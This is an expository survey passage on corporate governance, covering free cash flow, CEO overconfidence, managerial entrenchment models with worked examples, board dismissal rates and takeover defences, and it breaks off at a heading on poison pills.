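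The acquisitions with the largest recorded losses for buyers' shareholders also involved highly valued buyers. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005) calculated that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s. A few deals by companies with extremely high share prices account for the difference. Without those deals, buyers' shareholders would have made money over the four years.

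A manager can build an empire with shares as well as cash, so overvalued shares don't rule out empire building. Lie and Liu give the telecommunications company WorldCom as an example. Jensen came to think that high share prices caused bad acquisitions, because managers needed rapid growth to justify the price. But the evidence since Harford casts serious doubt on the narrower claim that a large cash reserve usually leads to bad acquisitions.

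### Managers who believe their own plans

A chief executive may overpay for a company because he overestimates what he can do with it. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, identified overconfident executives by their personal investments. Most chief executives have too much of their wealth tied up in the company and ought to cash in their stock options once the share price has risen far enough. Some keep their options for years, which suggests that they expect the price to rise much further.

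These executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. The effect was largest when the deal took them into a new industry and when they didn't need to raise outside money. When they announced a bid, their company's share price fell by 0.9% on average, compared with 0.1% for other executives. The pattern resembles empire building by managers with free cash flow, except that these executives kept their own wealth invested in the company. Managers who knew they were wasting its money would have had good reason to sell.

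Overconfidence can explain ruinous acquisitions by chief executives who own large stakes in their companies, but it doesn't explain every case. Managers who bought out their critics and awarded themselves part of a legal settlement were acting in their own interest.

### Investment over a chief executive's tenure

A manager's confidence and influence can both grow with time in the job. In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) followed 2,991 American companies through 5,420 changes of chief executive between 1980 and 2009. New chief executives tended to sell or close businesses in their first three years and to expand later. Annual investment, which had a median of 24% of a company's capital stock, was about six percentage points lower in those first years. For a company with $1 billion of plant and equipment, that is about $60 million less a year.

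New chief executives often take over when a company is in trouble, which might explain the early cuts. Pan and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had died or fallen ill, had retired after good results, or had left without any other change in the top team. The cycle was about as large in every group. Newcomers mainly got rid of poorly performing businesses that their predecessors had started. They acted more slowly if they had belonged to the old management or if it still had a strong presence on the board.

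Executives invested more later in their tenure, but the quality of their investments declined. Investors reacted worse to acquisitions made late in an executive's tenure, and the next chief executive was more likely to dispose of businesses that dated from those years. This decline suggests that investment did not rise simply because successful executives stay longer and find more good projects.

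Pan and colleagues trace the change to the board. As more directors joined under the current chief executive, the company invested more and its acquisitions got worse. To check that growth wasn't causing the new appointments, they looked at vacancies left by retiring directors, which should have little to do with the executive's ability or the company's prospects, and found the same result. This is the best evidence here that managers expand too much when fewer people are in a position to refuse them. It can't establish why managers want to expand, because a deferential board will approve overconfident plans as readily as self-serving ones.

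### Taking the cash away

Jensen's remedies, dividends and debt, have the attraction that they restrain a chief executive whether he is selfish or mistaken.

Managers can cut dividends later, so a promise to keep paying them is weak, even if investors punish companies that break it. Debt is more binding. If the company with $600 million of free cash flow borrows $5 billion at 8% and uses the money to buy back shares, it must pay $400 million a year in interest. Its managers have only $200 million left to waste, and if they miss a payment, the lenders can take the company to court. This works only if the shareholders receive the borrowed money. The companies that won lawsuits borrowed and kept the money, which gave their managers more to spend.

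Share prices generally moved as Jensen expected. When companies exchanged shares for debt or otherwise increased their borrowing without keeping the money, their share prices rose by between 2.2% and 21.9% over two days. Most changes in the opposite direction lowered share prices. Part of the gain comes from tax, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits. But prices also rose when companies swapped ordinary shares for preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and bring no tax advantage.

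The oil companies Phillips, Unocal and Arco each bought back at least a quarter of their shares, raised dividends and cut exploration. Phillips and Unocal did so under threat of takeover. Shareholders in all three companies gained between 20% and 35%. Diamond Shamrock cut its dividend by 43% and increased exploration by $100 million a year, and its market value fell by 2% on the day it announced the plan.

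In a leveraged buyout, investors buy the whole company, largely with borrowed money, and take it off the stock market. In the 1980s these companies often had ten dollars of debt for every dollar of shares, and their top managers commonly received 15 to 20% of the shares. *The Effects of Management Buyouts on Operating Performance and Value* (Kaplan, 1989) studied 76 large buyouts completed between 1980 and 1986. In the three years after a buyout, operating income rose and capital spending fell, as one would expect if the companies had been investing too much. But buyouts increase both the managers' stake and the company's debt, so the improvement can't be credited to debt alone.

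Heavy borrowing also makes default more likely. Jensen observed in 1986 that very few buyouts had gone bankrupt, but thought a proper test would need another recession. One came in 1990, and roughly a quarter of the large buyouts from the second half of the 1980s defaulted. A company that is growing quickly, and so has no free cash flow, has little to gain from the discipline of debt.

By 1989 Jensen expected companies of this kind to replace the large public corporation. Buyouts did become a major industry, with deals worth $350 billion in 2019, but public companies remain, and many of them now regularly pay out cash. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) reports that companies mature enough to pay out their earnings dominate the stock market by both value and profits. Their managers may still keep more than they should, but most clearly pay out some cash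 that they could have kept.

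## How managers make themselves costly to replace

A chief executive who spends spare cash on expansion may be protecting his job as well as enlarging the company. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argued that managers favour manager-specific investments, which are worth more under the present manager than under any successor and so make him expensive to replace.

Their main example is a railroad with plenty of free cash flow. The chief executive can upgrade the railroad or pay a larger dividend, and the dividend would be better for shareholders. He chooses the upgrade because he knows railroads better than anyone else the board could hire. The more money the company has tied up in railroads, the more his skill is worth to it, and the more he can ask for in return.

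Lower-level employees can also make themselves costly to replace. A secretary can design a filing system that nobody else understands. A plant manager can hide details from headquarters, or always have a project underway that only he can finish. They can do this without owning any of the business because they use their employer's resources.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers invest too much in assets that are useful only in one relationship, because the money belongs to the shareholders. Earlier economists had mostly worried about underinvestment. Someone who pays for such an asset themselves tends to invest too little, because the other party can take advantage of them afterwards.

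### How an investment becomes bargaining power

In the model, the manager invests and then negotiates his pay. The board doesn't stop him because it either knows too little to judge the investment or likes his general strategy. Even several years after an acquisition, directors may struggle to tell whether he overpaid by 10%.

By the time the manager and the board negotiate, the cost of the investment is sunk, meaning that the company cannot get the money back. A specialised plant that would sell only at a large loss suits the manager's purpose well, but hiring extra workers does not, because a successor can easily dismiss them. Since the money is gone whoever is in charge, the board considers only whether the manager or the next best candidate would earn more from the assets the company now has. The directors may need the manager more than they did before, even if they regret the investment.

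The company's value under the present manager, before it pays him, is

V = a·B(I) − p·I

Here I is the amount of investment and p is the cost of each unit. The manager's ability to run this kind of business is a, and B(I) is the profit that the investment brings per unit of ability, with future profits converted to their value today. More investment raises B, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The owners want to keep investing until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

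a·B′(I) = p

B′(I) is the amount that one more unit adds to B.

A replacement with the lower ability a_alt would earn only a_alt·B(I) from the same assets, so keeping the present manager is worth (a − a_alt)·B(I) to the company. He receives a fraction f′ of each extra dollar of this gap, as salary, perquisites or pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates. His stake is β. He stops investing where

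β[a·B′(I) − p] + (1 − β)·f′·B′(I)·(a − a_alt) = 0

The first term is the change in the value of the manager's shares from one more unit of investment, before counting his pay. The second is the increase in his pay, minus the part he pays for himself as a shareholder. At the owners' preferred level of investment, the first term is zero but the second is still positive, so he keeps investing until the loss on his shares equals the net gain in pay.

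### A manager who is one percent better

Suppose B = 2√I, p = 1, a = 10 and a_alt = 9.9, with money in millions of dollars. The manager is only about 1% better than his replacement, and the board pays him half the difference, so f′ = 0.5. For this formula B′(I) is 1/√I. The owners' condition becomes 10/√I = 1, so they want to invest $100 million, which makes the company worth $100 million after the cost of the investment. The manager's condition becomes

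√I = 10 + 0.05·(1 − β)/β

| Manager's stake | Investment ($ million) | Company's value before his pay ($ million) | His pay ($ million) | Return on the last dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' preferred level | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| 20% | 104 | 100 | 1.02 | $0.98 |
| 5% | 120 | 99 | 1.10 | $0.91 |
| 2% | 155 | 94 | 1.25 | $0.80 |
| 0.5% | 398 | 1 | 2.00 | $0.50 |

With a 2% stake, the manager costs the company $6 million to raise his pay by about $250,000, and he loses roughly half of that raise on his own shares. With a 0.5% stake, he destroys almost all of the company's value to double his pay.

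In the last case, the manager spends four times what the owners want, so a real board would stop the spending or the company would run out of cash. Shleifer and Vishny left such limits out of the equations, but they expected the board or a hostile buyer to step in when profits fell too far. The milder cases are more plausible, because directors could easily mistake an investment that returns 91 cents on the dollar for a sound one.

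The manager's pay in this example is an agency rent, a gain beyond what the company would need to offer to hire him. The model assumes he could earn nothing elsewhere, so all his pay is rent. As the table shows, small rents can lead to much larger waste, so executive pay is a poor measure of how much entrenchment costs shareholders.

Shareholders can lose even on a good investment if it lets the manager claim more of the profit. A board might therefore turn down a profitable project that would make him too powerful. To win approval, he would have to promise not to exploit his position later, but he cannot make that promise binding.

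### Why it helps with almost any aim

The model holds whatever managers ultimately want. Shleifer and Vishny mention wealth, fame and perquisites, but ask only how a manager should position himself to pursue such aims. A manager who is costly to replace can bargain for a higher salary, or get the board to go along with a grand headquarters or gifts to charity. Being hard to dismiss also helps a manager with a sincere but unpopular plan for the company. Some AI theorists similarly argue that power is useful for most goals.

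Shleifer and Vishny explain growth differently from Baumol, who treated sales as something managers wanted for their own sake. The manager in their model gets no pleasure from growth and expands only where he has an advantage. He may even keep the company too small in businesses where someone else would do better.

A manager whose skills no longer suit his company has good reason to buy a business that needs them. Suppose a company run by a marketing expert loses its technological lead and has to compete on price. The board would now do better with a cost-cutter, but if the marketing expert buys a company with established brands, his skills matter again. He benefits even if someone else could run the new business better, as long as he compares better with possible replacements there than in the old one. He may therefore overpay for the acquisition.

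Some managers gain little from being hard to replace. A founder who is close to retirement and owns a large stake may prefer to sell the company to somebody who can run it better, because he shares in the higher price.

A simpler explanation is that managers back the projects they enjoy and boards let them. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that a chief executive's position alone lets him do whatever he likes, and they think he has to work to acquire that power. But they admit that the simpler explanation would be extremely difficult to disprove, since any project a manager chooses could be one he enjoys.

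### Promises that leave with the manager

Relationships can also make a manager hard to replace. Suppose he promises a talented engineer a promotion in three years. If he puts it in a contract, the company must honour it whoever is in charge. If he gives only his word, the promise is an implicit contract that the engineer relies on him to keep, and she may quit if he leaves. The same can happen with suppliers and customers, so managers have a reason to keep promises unwritten even when a written contract would cost nothing.

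Explicit contracts can also protect a manager, such as a loan that falls due if the management changes. Directors can read and refuse such terms, but they have much more trouble monitoring personal promises. Shleifer and Vishny's example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making his very profitable films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left. Ross was among the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

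A company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even when firing him would have hurt shareholders. A fired executive can take customers and employees to a competitor, but if he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay him.

Cespa and Cestone, in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Managerial Entrenchment*, apply similar reasoning to social activists. When the protection of workers or the environment depends on the chief executive's goodwill, an inefficient chief executive can win activists' support by providing that protection. Cespa and Cestone argue that companies should make the protection institutional, so that it survives a change of management. Activists then have no reason to defend an inefficient chief executive, and the company becomes more valuable.

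### Managers who are no better than their replacements

A manager can be expensive to replace even if he has no special skill. In *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment, and Strategic Inertia*, Casamatta and Guembel (2010) consider a chief executive who chooses a strategy that will affect profits after he leaves, an effect they call a legacy.

After a bad year, nobody knows whether the strategy was wrong or unlucky. The chief executive who chose it is eager for it to succeed, because success would show that he chose well. A successor would get less credit for making someone else's strategy work, so the board would have to pay him more to work equally hard.

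Suppose that working hard costs either manager the equivalent of $300,000 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, but only if the strategy is sound. After the bad year, there is a 50% chance that it is, so hard work raises the overall chance of success by 15 percentage points. A successor would therefore need a success bonus of $2 million to make the effort worthwhile (15% of $2 million is $300,000). If success would also restore the incumbent's reputation, and he values that at $500,000, he needs a bonus of only $1.5 million. The board keeps him because he is cheaper to motivate, even though both would do the job equally well.

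A manager who is costly to replace faces a weaker threat of dismissal, so he has less reason to work hard from the start. Shareholders may still be better off overall if managers care a great deal about their reputations. Gümbel's (2010) summary of *Managerial Legacies, Entrenchment, and Strategic Inertia* contrasts this account with the usual view that entrenchment comes from weak boards.

An incumbent who cares about his reputation has some reason to want a new strategy to fail, because its failure would suggest that his original choice was right. The board therefore hires a new manager whenever it changes strategy. Because a new manager costs more, the board sometimes keeps the old strategy even when it knows that another is more likely to succeed. Casamatta and Guembel call this strategic inertia.

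An earlier draft, Casamatta and Guembel (2007), illustrated this with DaimlerChrysler. Jürgen Schrempp had merged Daimler with Chrysler in 1998 and bought large stakes in Mitsubishi and Hyundai to build a worldwide transport company. Years of poor results followed, yet the board renewed his mandate in early 2005. A few months later it decided to replace him with Dieter Zetsche and abandon the worldwide strategy. Casamatta and Guembel accept that the board probably chose Zetsche partly for his reputation for cutting costs at Chrysler. The case therefore fits an explanation based on specific skills as well as one based on legacies.

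The 2007 draft's broader evidence has the same weakness. Among minicomputer makers, for example, replacing the chief executive made a change of strategy more likely, but that would also happen if boards simply looked for someone with the skills the new strategy required. Casamatta and Guembel said that nobody had tested their predictions directly.

### What researchers have been able to test

Researchers have made the most progress on f′, the manager's share of the value he brings. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, examined 149 sudden deaths of senior American executives between 1991 and 2008. They compared the change in share price with how much more the executive earned than a replacement probably would. Share prices generally did worse after the deaths of unusually well-paid executives, which suggests that investors thought these executives had been worth more. From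 this relationship they estimated that a chief executive keeps about 65% of each extra dollar he is worth to the company, with a plausible range of 52% to 85%. The share price rose in 63 of the 149 cases, so investors apparently thought those executives had cost more than they contributed.

Other methods give very different estimates. Two studies that model how companies of different sizes compete for talent put the chief executive's share at about 2% and 20%. Taylor (2013), in *CEO Wage Dynamics*, estimated that chief executives capture about half the gain when good news raises the board's opinion of their ability, and bear none of the loss when bad news lowers it. The 50% in the worked example is therefore plausible but far from established.

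A large share doesn't show that managers created their bargaining power by wasting money, because they may simply be talented. Taylor found no sign that weak governance explained his results, and thought that executives accepted lower pay in return for protection against pay cuts. Chollete and Merkurieva (2022) come closer to Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism by estimating a model of the market for chief executives that includes the cost of replacing them. They attribute most of the growth in pay to incumbents extracting more of the value of their match with the company, and about a quarter to headhunting. Their model does not show whether the incumbents had invested in order to gain that leverage.

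Shleifer and Vishny also predicted that managers would keep businesses that suit their own experience and sell the others. Huang (2014), in *Managerial expertise, corporate decisions and firm value*, found that chief executives of diversified companies were more likely to sell divisions in industries they knew less well. After these sales, operating performance improved and the shares beat expectations for three years on average. Sales that narrowed the company's focus without bringing it closer to the chief executive's experience brought no lasting gain. A manager serving the shareholders would have made the same sales as one trying to entrench himself, and Shleifer and Vishny expected such sales to raise a company's value either way.

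Acquisitions should be better evidence, because a manager seeking bargaining power would overpay for businesses that suit him. Board Agenda's *CEOs who play to type win the market* (2021) instead reports that share prices tended to do better when an acquisition matched the chief executive's background as a generalist or a specialist. This is evidence that experience is useful, but it doesn't rule out entrenchment. In the worked example, the first $100 million of investment benefits the owners and only the rest is waste, so a study of average returns could easily miss the waste.

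The same $100 million also makes the manager harder to replace. Shleifer and Vishny agree that most investments that build on a manager's strengths probably benefit shareholders, so being hard to replace is weak evidence that a manager has done anything wrong. Better evidence would be that he kept investing after the returns fell below the cost, but none of these studies measures that directly.

### Keeping managers replaceable

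When directors cannot judge each investment, a simple limit may work better. Many headquarters give each division a fixed capital budget, or approve only projects with an expected return well above the cost of capital. These limits shelve some good projects even when the company can raise money cheaply, but Shleifer and Vishny explain them as protection against division managers who would otherwise keep investing to make themselves harder to replace. A budget also slows managers' investment, so headquarters can see how they perform before giving them more money. In the worked example, a cap of $120 million would hold the loss of value below $1 million however small the manager's stake.

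The company can also improve the alternative to the present manager. Cambridge Judge Business School's *CEO sudden death research answers vexed question of top executives pay* recommends having good deputies who could take over. If a capable deputy raised a_alt from 9.9 to 9.95, the manager with a 2% stake would invest $126 million instead of $155 million, and the loss would fall from $6 million to $1.5 million. The manager may not welcome such a deputy, so the board has to take an interest in who the deputies are.

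Boards can also choose a chief executive whose ambitions suit the company. If the railroad's directors want dividends, they should avoid appointing someone devoted to railroads. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenges of Succeeding a Long-Tenured CEO* (2023) suggests term limits if performance declines over a long tenure, although a fixed limit would also remove executives who are still doing well.

Finally, Shleifer and Vishny suggest giving managers some job security or generous severance pay. A manager with less to lose from dismissal has less reason to spend the company's money on preventing it. This may be cheaper for shareholders than the wasteful investments, but it protects bad managers as well as good ones.

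## Why boards seldom dismiss chief executives

Directors of American companies can dismiss the chief executive, but researchers usually find that boards dismiss only 2 or 3% of chief executives a year. The rate may be low because directors are too reluctant to act, or because most chief executives deserve to stay. Researchers may also be missing many dismissals.

### How a board decides

A board can't observe a chief executive's ability directly. It sees profits, which also depend on the economy, competitors and luck, and it revises its opinion as results come in. Economists model this as Bayesian learning, in which the board starts with a general expectation and relies more on the executive's own record as it grows.

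Suppose a company has $4 billion of assets. Measure ability by how many percentage points the chief executive adds to the annual return on assets, compared with an average replacement. Ability varies between executives with a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck moves each year's return with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the return has differed from normal by an average of x points over n years, the board's best estimate of his ability is

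n·x / (n + 4)

The 4 is the variance of luck (16) divided by the variance of ability (4). The estimate of ability is −1 point after one year at 5 points below normal, and −2.5 points after four such years.

An estimate of −1 means keeping the chief executive should cost the company about $40 million a year, or $200 million if he would otherwise stay another five years. If severance, the search for a successor and the disruption would cost $50 million, shareholders would want him replaced. But directors who dread the confrontation, or who would lose a friend, may act as if replacing him would cost $250 million, and keep him.

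Profits are a noisy measure of a chief executive's ability, so boards may take a long time to learn how able one is. In a 2025 draft, *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, Lyman estimates that about 40% of the initial uncertainty about a chief executive remains after 15 years. Some weak executives are also lucky. Lyman estimates that roughly one in four executives in the top 10% of their peers by pay is less able than the average replacement.

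### Why dismissals are hard to count

American securities rules require a company to report a chief executive's departure within four business days, but not to explain it. About 31% of announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), an analysis by exechange, a firm that tracks these departures. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" after 17 months. In a regulatory filing the next day, the company called his departure a termination without cause.

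Researchers therefore have to infer which departures were dismissals. Most use press reports, the executive's age and the circumstances of the departure, and they class almost everyone who leaves at 60 or older as retired. Using this method, Lyman found that boards at listed North American companies dismissed about 3% of chief executives a year between the mid-1990s and 2019, and that these dismissals made up a quarter of all departures.

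exechange scores each departure from 0 to 10 on signs of pressure, such as short notice, a short tenure or a weak share price, and counts scores of 8 or more as forced. On this measure, boards forced out 39.8% of the chief executives who left companies in the Russell 3000 index in 2025, just below the record of 41.6% in 2024. The 2024 figure represents 134 people, or about 4.5% of the companies in the index, compared with 48 people in 2017. The two methods are too different for a direct comparison with Lyman's 3%.

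The most recent counts for the S&P 500 include all chief executive departures, not just dismissals. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, an annual report by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, lists 59 in 2025 and 58 in 2024, or nearly 12% of the companies each year. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* lists 30 in the first half of 2026, down from 36 a year earlier. If the share of departures that were forced in 2025 was the same as in the Russell 3000, boards dismissed nearly 5% of S&P 500 chief executives that year, but that share may well differ between large and small companies.

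Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) found that 45% of the S&P 500 chief executives who left in 2025 had served five years or less. Outside pressure may have played a part. Russell Reynolds Associates cites Barclays research that found a record 32 chief executives resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 24 in 2023.

### How reluctant directors seem to be

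Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, asked how costly dismissing a chief executive must seem to directors, given how rarely they do it. He took departures between 1970 and 2006 from the Forbes lists of executive pay and used *Wall Street Journal* reports to decide which were dismissals. Boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year. He then built a model in which a board learns about a chief executive's ability from profits and other information, such as market share and the progress of new projects, and replaces the chief executive when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Finally, he calculated the cost at which the model's dismissal rate would match the real one.

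Taylor found that the average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Part of this is a real cost to the company, such as severance, search fees and disruption. Taylor attributed most of it to entrenchment, meaning directors' personal reluctance to dismiss a chief executive rather than a loss shareholders would bear. Directors may dislike the stress of a dismissal or the loss of an ally, or they may put a comfortable working relationship ahead of shareholder value. His model predicts that shareholder value would rise by 3% if this reluctance disappeared and nothing else changed.

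Taylor gave Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of his business school, much larger figures of $300 million in real costs and $1 billion in entrenchment. The $1.3 billion total and the $200 million both measure the whole cost as directors perceive it, including entrenchment. The gap probably reflects company size. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) gives Taylor's estimate as 6% of a company's assets, which is $200 million for a company with $3.3 billion of assets and $1.3 billion for one with about $22 billion.

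When Taylor looked only at the larger half of the S&P 500, he found an entrenchment cost close to zero, so $1 billion should not be taken as the typical cost at a very large company. Managers own the smallest stakes at the largest companies, yet the directors there seem to be the least reluctant to remove them. Taylor suggests that these directors are more visible and so care more about their public reputations. He also found less entrenchment after 1990 than before, which he attributes partly to shareholder activism.

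Without entrenchment, boards in Taylor's model would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year, about as many as now leave S&P 500 companies for any reason. Shareholder value would rise by only 3%, because boards already remove the very worst executives and most of the additional dismissals would involve people who were only somewhat below average. Each replacement also has costs, and a bad chief executive can do damage before the board recognises the problem.

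The gain might be even smaller in practice, because fewer people might want the job. Dismissal does lasting harm to an executive's career. Taylor cites research showing that dismissed executives who go on to run another company typically run one that is 90% smaller. In his summary of the paper, he accepts that shareholders may sensibly choose a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive, even though they will later wish the board would dismiss some of the executives it keeps.

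Taylor infers entrenchment from a lack of dismissals, so any good reason for patience that he leaves out of his model will look like entrenchment. Remesal used a different model, which estimates the number of dismissals from the pattern of all departures. He put the dismissal rate at only 1.2% a year but the cost of replacement at 3.4% of assets, or $64 million for the median company. In both studies, boards act as if dismissal is expensive, but the estimated cost depends heavily on the model and the data.

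### Departures that look voluntary

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, think that the usual counts miss about half of the departures that poor performance causes. They don't try to decide who was fired. They assume that when a company is doing extremely well, any departure has nothing to do with performance. If chief executives leave more often at companies with worse results, they attribute the difference to those results:

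P_perf = (P_all − P_other) / (1 − P_other)

P_all is the chance that a chief executive whose company performs at a certain level leaves in a given year, and P_other is that chance at the best-performing companies. P_perf is the chance that a chief executive leaves because of performance. The division accounts for chief executives who would have left that year anyway.

Each year, 6.8% of chief executives at the best-performing 5% of companies left in departures that the usual method classifies as voluntary, compared with 13.7% at the worst-performing 5%. If these departures were unrelated to performance, the two rates should be about the same. The difference suggests that poor results caused about half of the "voluntary" departures at the worst companies.

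Across all companies, Jenter and Lewellen estimate that performance caused between 38% and 55% of departures. The difference from the usual count is greatest for long-serving executives:

| Time in the job | Departures classed as forced, per year | Departures caused by performance, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| Years 7–8 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Year 17 and later | 1.0% | 5.3% |

Other researchers had taken the steep fall in forced departures as evidence that chief executives become entrenched over time. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of this fall to the age rule, since long-serving executives are usually old enough that researchers class their departures as retirements. They also found a high rate of performance-related departures among founders, whom most people regard as especially entrenched. They conclude that entrenchment is limited.

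Some of these executives may have left struggling companies without pressure from the board. Even if boards forced out all of them, 5 to 7% a year would be well below the 13% that Taylor's model predicts without entrenchment. But if boards remove two or three times as many executives as Taylor counted, they are probably less reluctant to dismiss them than he estimated. The link between departures and performance can also be weak in a particular year. The Conference Board, a business research group, reports that in 2025 chief executives left 14% of the worst-performing quarter of S&P 500 companies and 12% of the rest.

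Jenter and Lewellen also find that boards respond to the last three or four years of a chief executive's record and largely ignore earlier ones. This contradicts the simplest learning model, which assumes that ability never changes and so implies that a board should give every year equal weight, as in the formula for the $4 billion company. Favoring recent years makes sense if an executive who once suited the company can stop suiting it when the business changes.

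### How success can weaken the board

The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach proposed in 1998 that chief executives gain protection from dismissal through good results. In their model, the chief executive bargains with the board over his pay and how closely the directors will watch him. A new appointee has little bargaining power. After several good years, the directors believe he is better than any likely replacement, so he can bargain for more money, friendlier directors, or both.

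In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive can become hard to replace just by succeeding, because success lets him bargain for friendlier directors. The board agrees to them because it would lose more if he left, and because it has less reason to investigate someone who has already proved himself. If his performance later declines, the friendlier directors are slower to notice or to act. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager instead becomes hard to replace by spending the company's money on projects that suit his skills.

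If they are right, boards should become less independent during a chief executive's tenure, especially after good results, and more independent when a new one arrives. Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested this with records of American boards from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 16,000 chief executives. The long record let Graham and colleagues follow the same company, and often the same chief executive, over many years, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared different companies.

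The predicted changes appeared in the data, but they were tiny. The share of independent directors fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points for each year of the chief executive's tenure. At that rate, a board of ten would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with an insider. When a new chief executive took over, the share rose by only half a percentage point, equivalent to one ten-member board in twenty replacing a single insider with an independent director. The original makeup of a company's board predicted its later makeup far better than the chief executive's tenure or replacement did, even 30 years on.

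Boards followed the opposite pattern when the new chief executive came from outside the company. They became less independent at first and more independent later, perhaps because a newcomer needs advice from directors who know the business.

After 2002, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Since then, board independence has no longer declined over a chief executive's tenure, but long-serving chief executives have become more likely to be made chair of the board as well. This seems to fit Hermalin and Weisbach's earlier warning that a reform would change little if it left the chief executive's bargaining power intact.

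Graham and colleagues count a director as independent if he has never been an officer of the company and doesn't share the chief executive's surname. A close friend of the chief executive would count as independent, so a chief executive could win over the board without changing the number of independent directors. This may be why formal independence seems to matter so little. Lyman estimates that replacing a chief executive is effectively about 15% more costly for boards with few independent directors than for boards with many, and concludes that independence barely affects entrenchment. Remesal found a gap of only 4% at large companies, and at small companies the more independent boards faced the higher cost.

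Lyman finds that entrenchment raises pay. If a board is unlikely to dismiss the chief executive, it has to motivate him with larger rewards instead. He estimates that average pay would fall by 9.1% without entrenchment. The most able fifth of chief executives gain about $907,000 a year from entrenchment and the least able fifth only $45,000, so those who benefit most are mostly not the ones shareholders would want to remove.

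### Protecting directors or protecting the chief executive

Directors can defer too much to shareholders as well as to the chief executive. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, separate two pressures on a board. Directors have personal reasons not to dismiss the chief executive, who may be a friend or have influence over their jobs. They also have reasons not to defy shareholders, who may complain, sell their shares or try to replace the directors. Chief executives are better protected when directors have stronger personal reasons to avoid a dismissal, whereas reducing the pressure from shareholders protects the board.

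When a fall in the price of oil causes an oil company's profits to collapse, shareholders may blame the chief executive even though the directors know he has done well in the circumstances. A board that fears its shareholders may dismiss him. When oil prices are high, the same board may keep a bad chief executive because shareholders are happy. Fisman and colleagues point to a similar mistake in politics, where voters in oil-producing American states tend to re-elect their governors when the oil price rises and remove them when it drops.

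Protecting the board from shareholders should therefore have different effects depending on whether shareholders can tell ability from luck:

| At companies with protected boards | If shareholders judge correctly | If shareholders mistake luck for ability |
|---|---|---|
| Results before a dismissal | Worse | Better |
| Improvement after a dismissal | Larger | Larger |
| Results under chief executives who stay | Worse | Better |

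If shareholders judge executives correctly, a board protected from shareholder pressure keeps inferior executives and dismisses them only in the worst cases. If shareholders judge wrongly, a board exposed to that pressure dismisses unlucky executives after terrible results, while a protected board can judge executives on ability. Many earlier studies looked only at the improvement after a dismissal, which is the same in both cases.

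Fisman and colleagues examined dismissals at large American companies between 1994 and 2007. They measured protection by counting each company's defences against takeover, such as a staggered board, where only some directors are elected each year. Protection brought the greatest benefits where the chief executive was new or the board had many independent directors, which suggests that it helped most when the chief executive had little power over the board.

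The evidence is only suggestive, because companies choose many of their own takeover defences, and those that choose strong ones may differ in other ways. Fisman and colleagues also accept that these defences do more harm than good on average. Their findings concern only the decision whether to dismiss a chief executive, and a defence that helps a board to judge its chief executive fairly could still lead to waste elsewhere. Even so, the findings show why a low dismissal rate, or a weak link between dismissals and share prices, doesn't by itself prove that a board is protecting a bad manager.

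### When a long-serving chief executive dies

Share prices offer another way to judge whether boards keep chief executives too long. Chief executives usually leave for reasons connected with the company's prospects, so it is hard to tell whether investors are reacting to the departure or to the reasons for it. A sudden death largely avoids this problem. Graham and colleagues found that share prices did about three percentage points better after the sudden deaths of powerful chief executives than after those of less powerful ones. They counted chief executives as powerful if they had served for a long time, chaired the board or founded the company.

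This fits poorly with Hermalin and Weisbach's argument that chief executives gain power by being better than their likely replacements, since investors should then be especially sorry to lose the powerful ones. Graham and colleagues think it more likely that these executives had become entrenched or had used their influence over the choice of directors to keep the board weak.

The result can't show how much shareholders would gain if boards dismissed such executives. Investors may be wrong about the successor, or may expect the death to make a takeover more likely. And as Shleifer and Vishny pointed out, dismissing an executive can hurt shareholders even when his death would help them. Long-serving chief executives who die in office are also unusual, because most of their peers have already retired. They may have been the least willing to leave.

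## Legal defences against takeovers and shareholder votes

If a board won't dismiss a chief executive, someone outside the company can still remove him. A buyer can acquire most of the shares and appoint new directors, or a dissident shareholder can persuade the others to elect them. Companies have developed legal ways to block both, and American courts have allowed most of these defences.

### How outsiders replace managers

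Suppose a company has 100 million shares that trade at $50 and would be worth $65 under better managers. A shareholder with a tiny stake would gain almost nothing by campaigning for a change. A buyer who acquires every share at $60 pays the sellers an extra $1 billion and still makes $500 million. Buying the company against the board's wishes is a hostile takeover. The buyer usually makes a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners at a stated price. Alternatively, a dissident can start a proxy contest by nominating rival directors and asking the other shareholders for their votes.

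As Marris argued, the threat of a takeover can restrain even managers who never face a bid. The threat was real in the 1980s, when 143 of the Fortune 500 companies, or 28%, lost their independence, according to Ma and Shleifer. Not all of those takeovers were hostile, but managers had good reason to look for protection.

### How a poison pill dilutes a buyer

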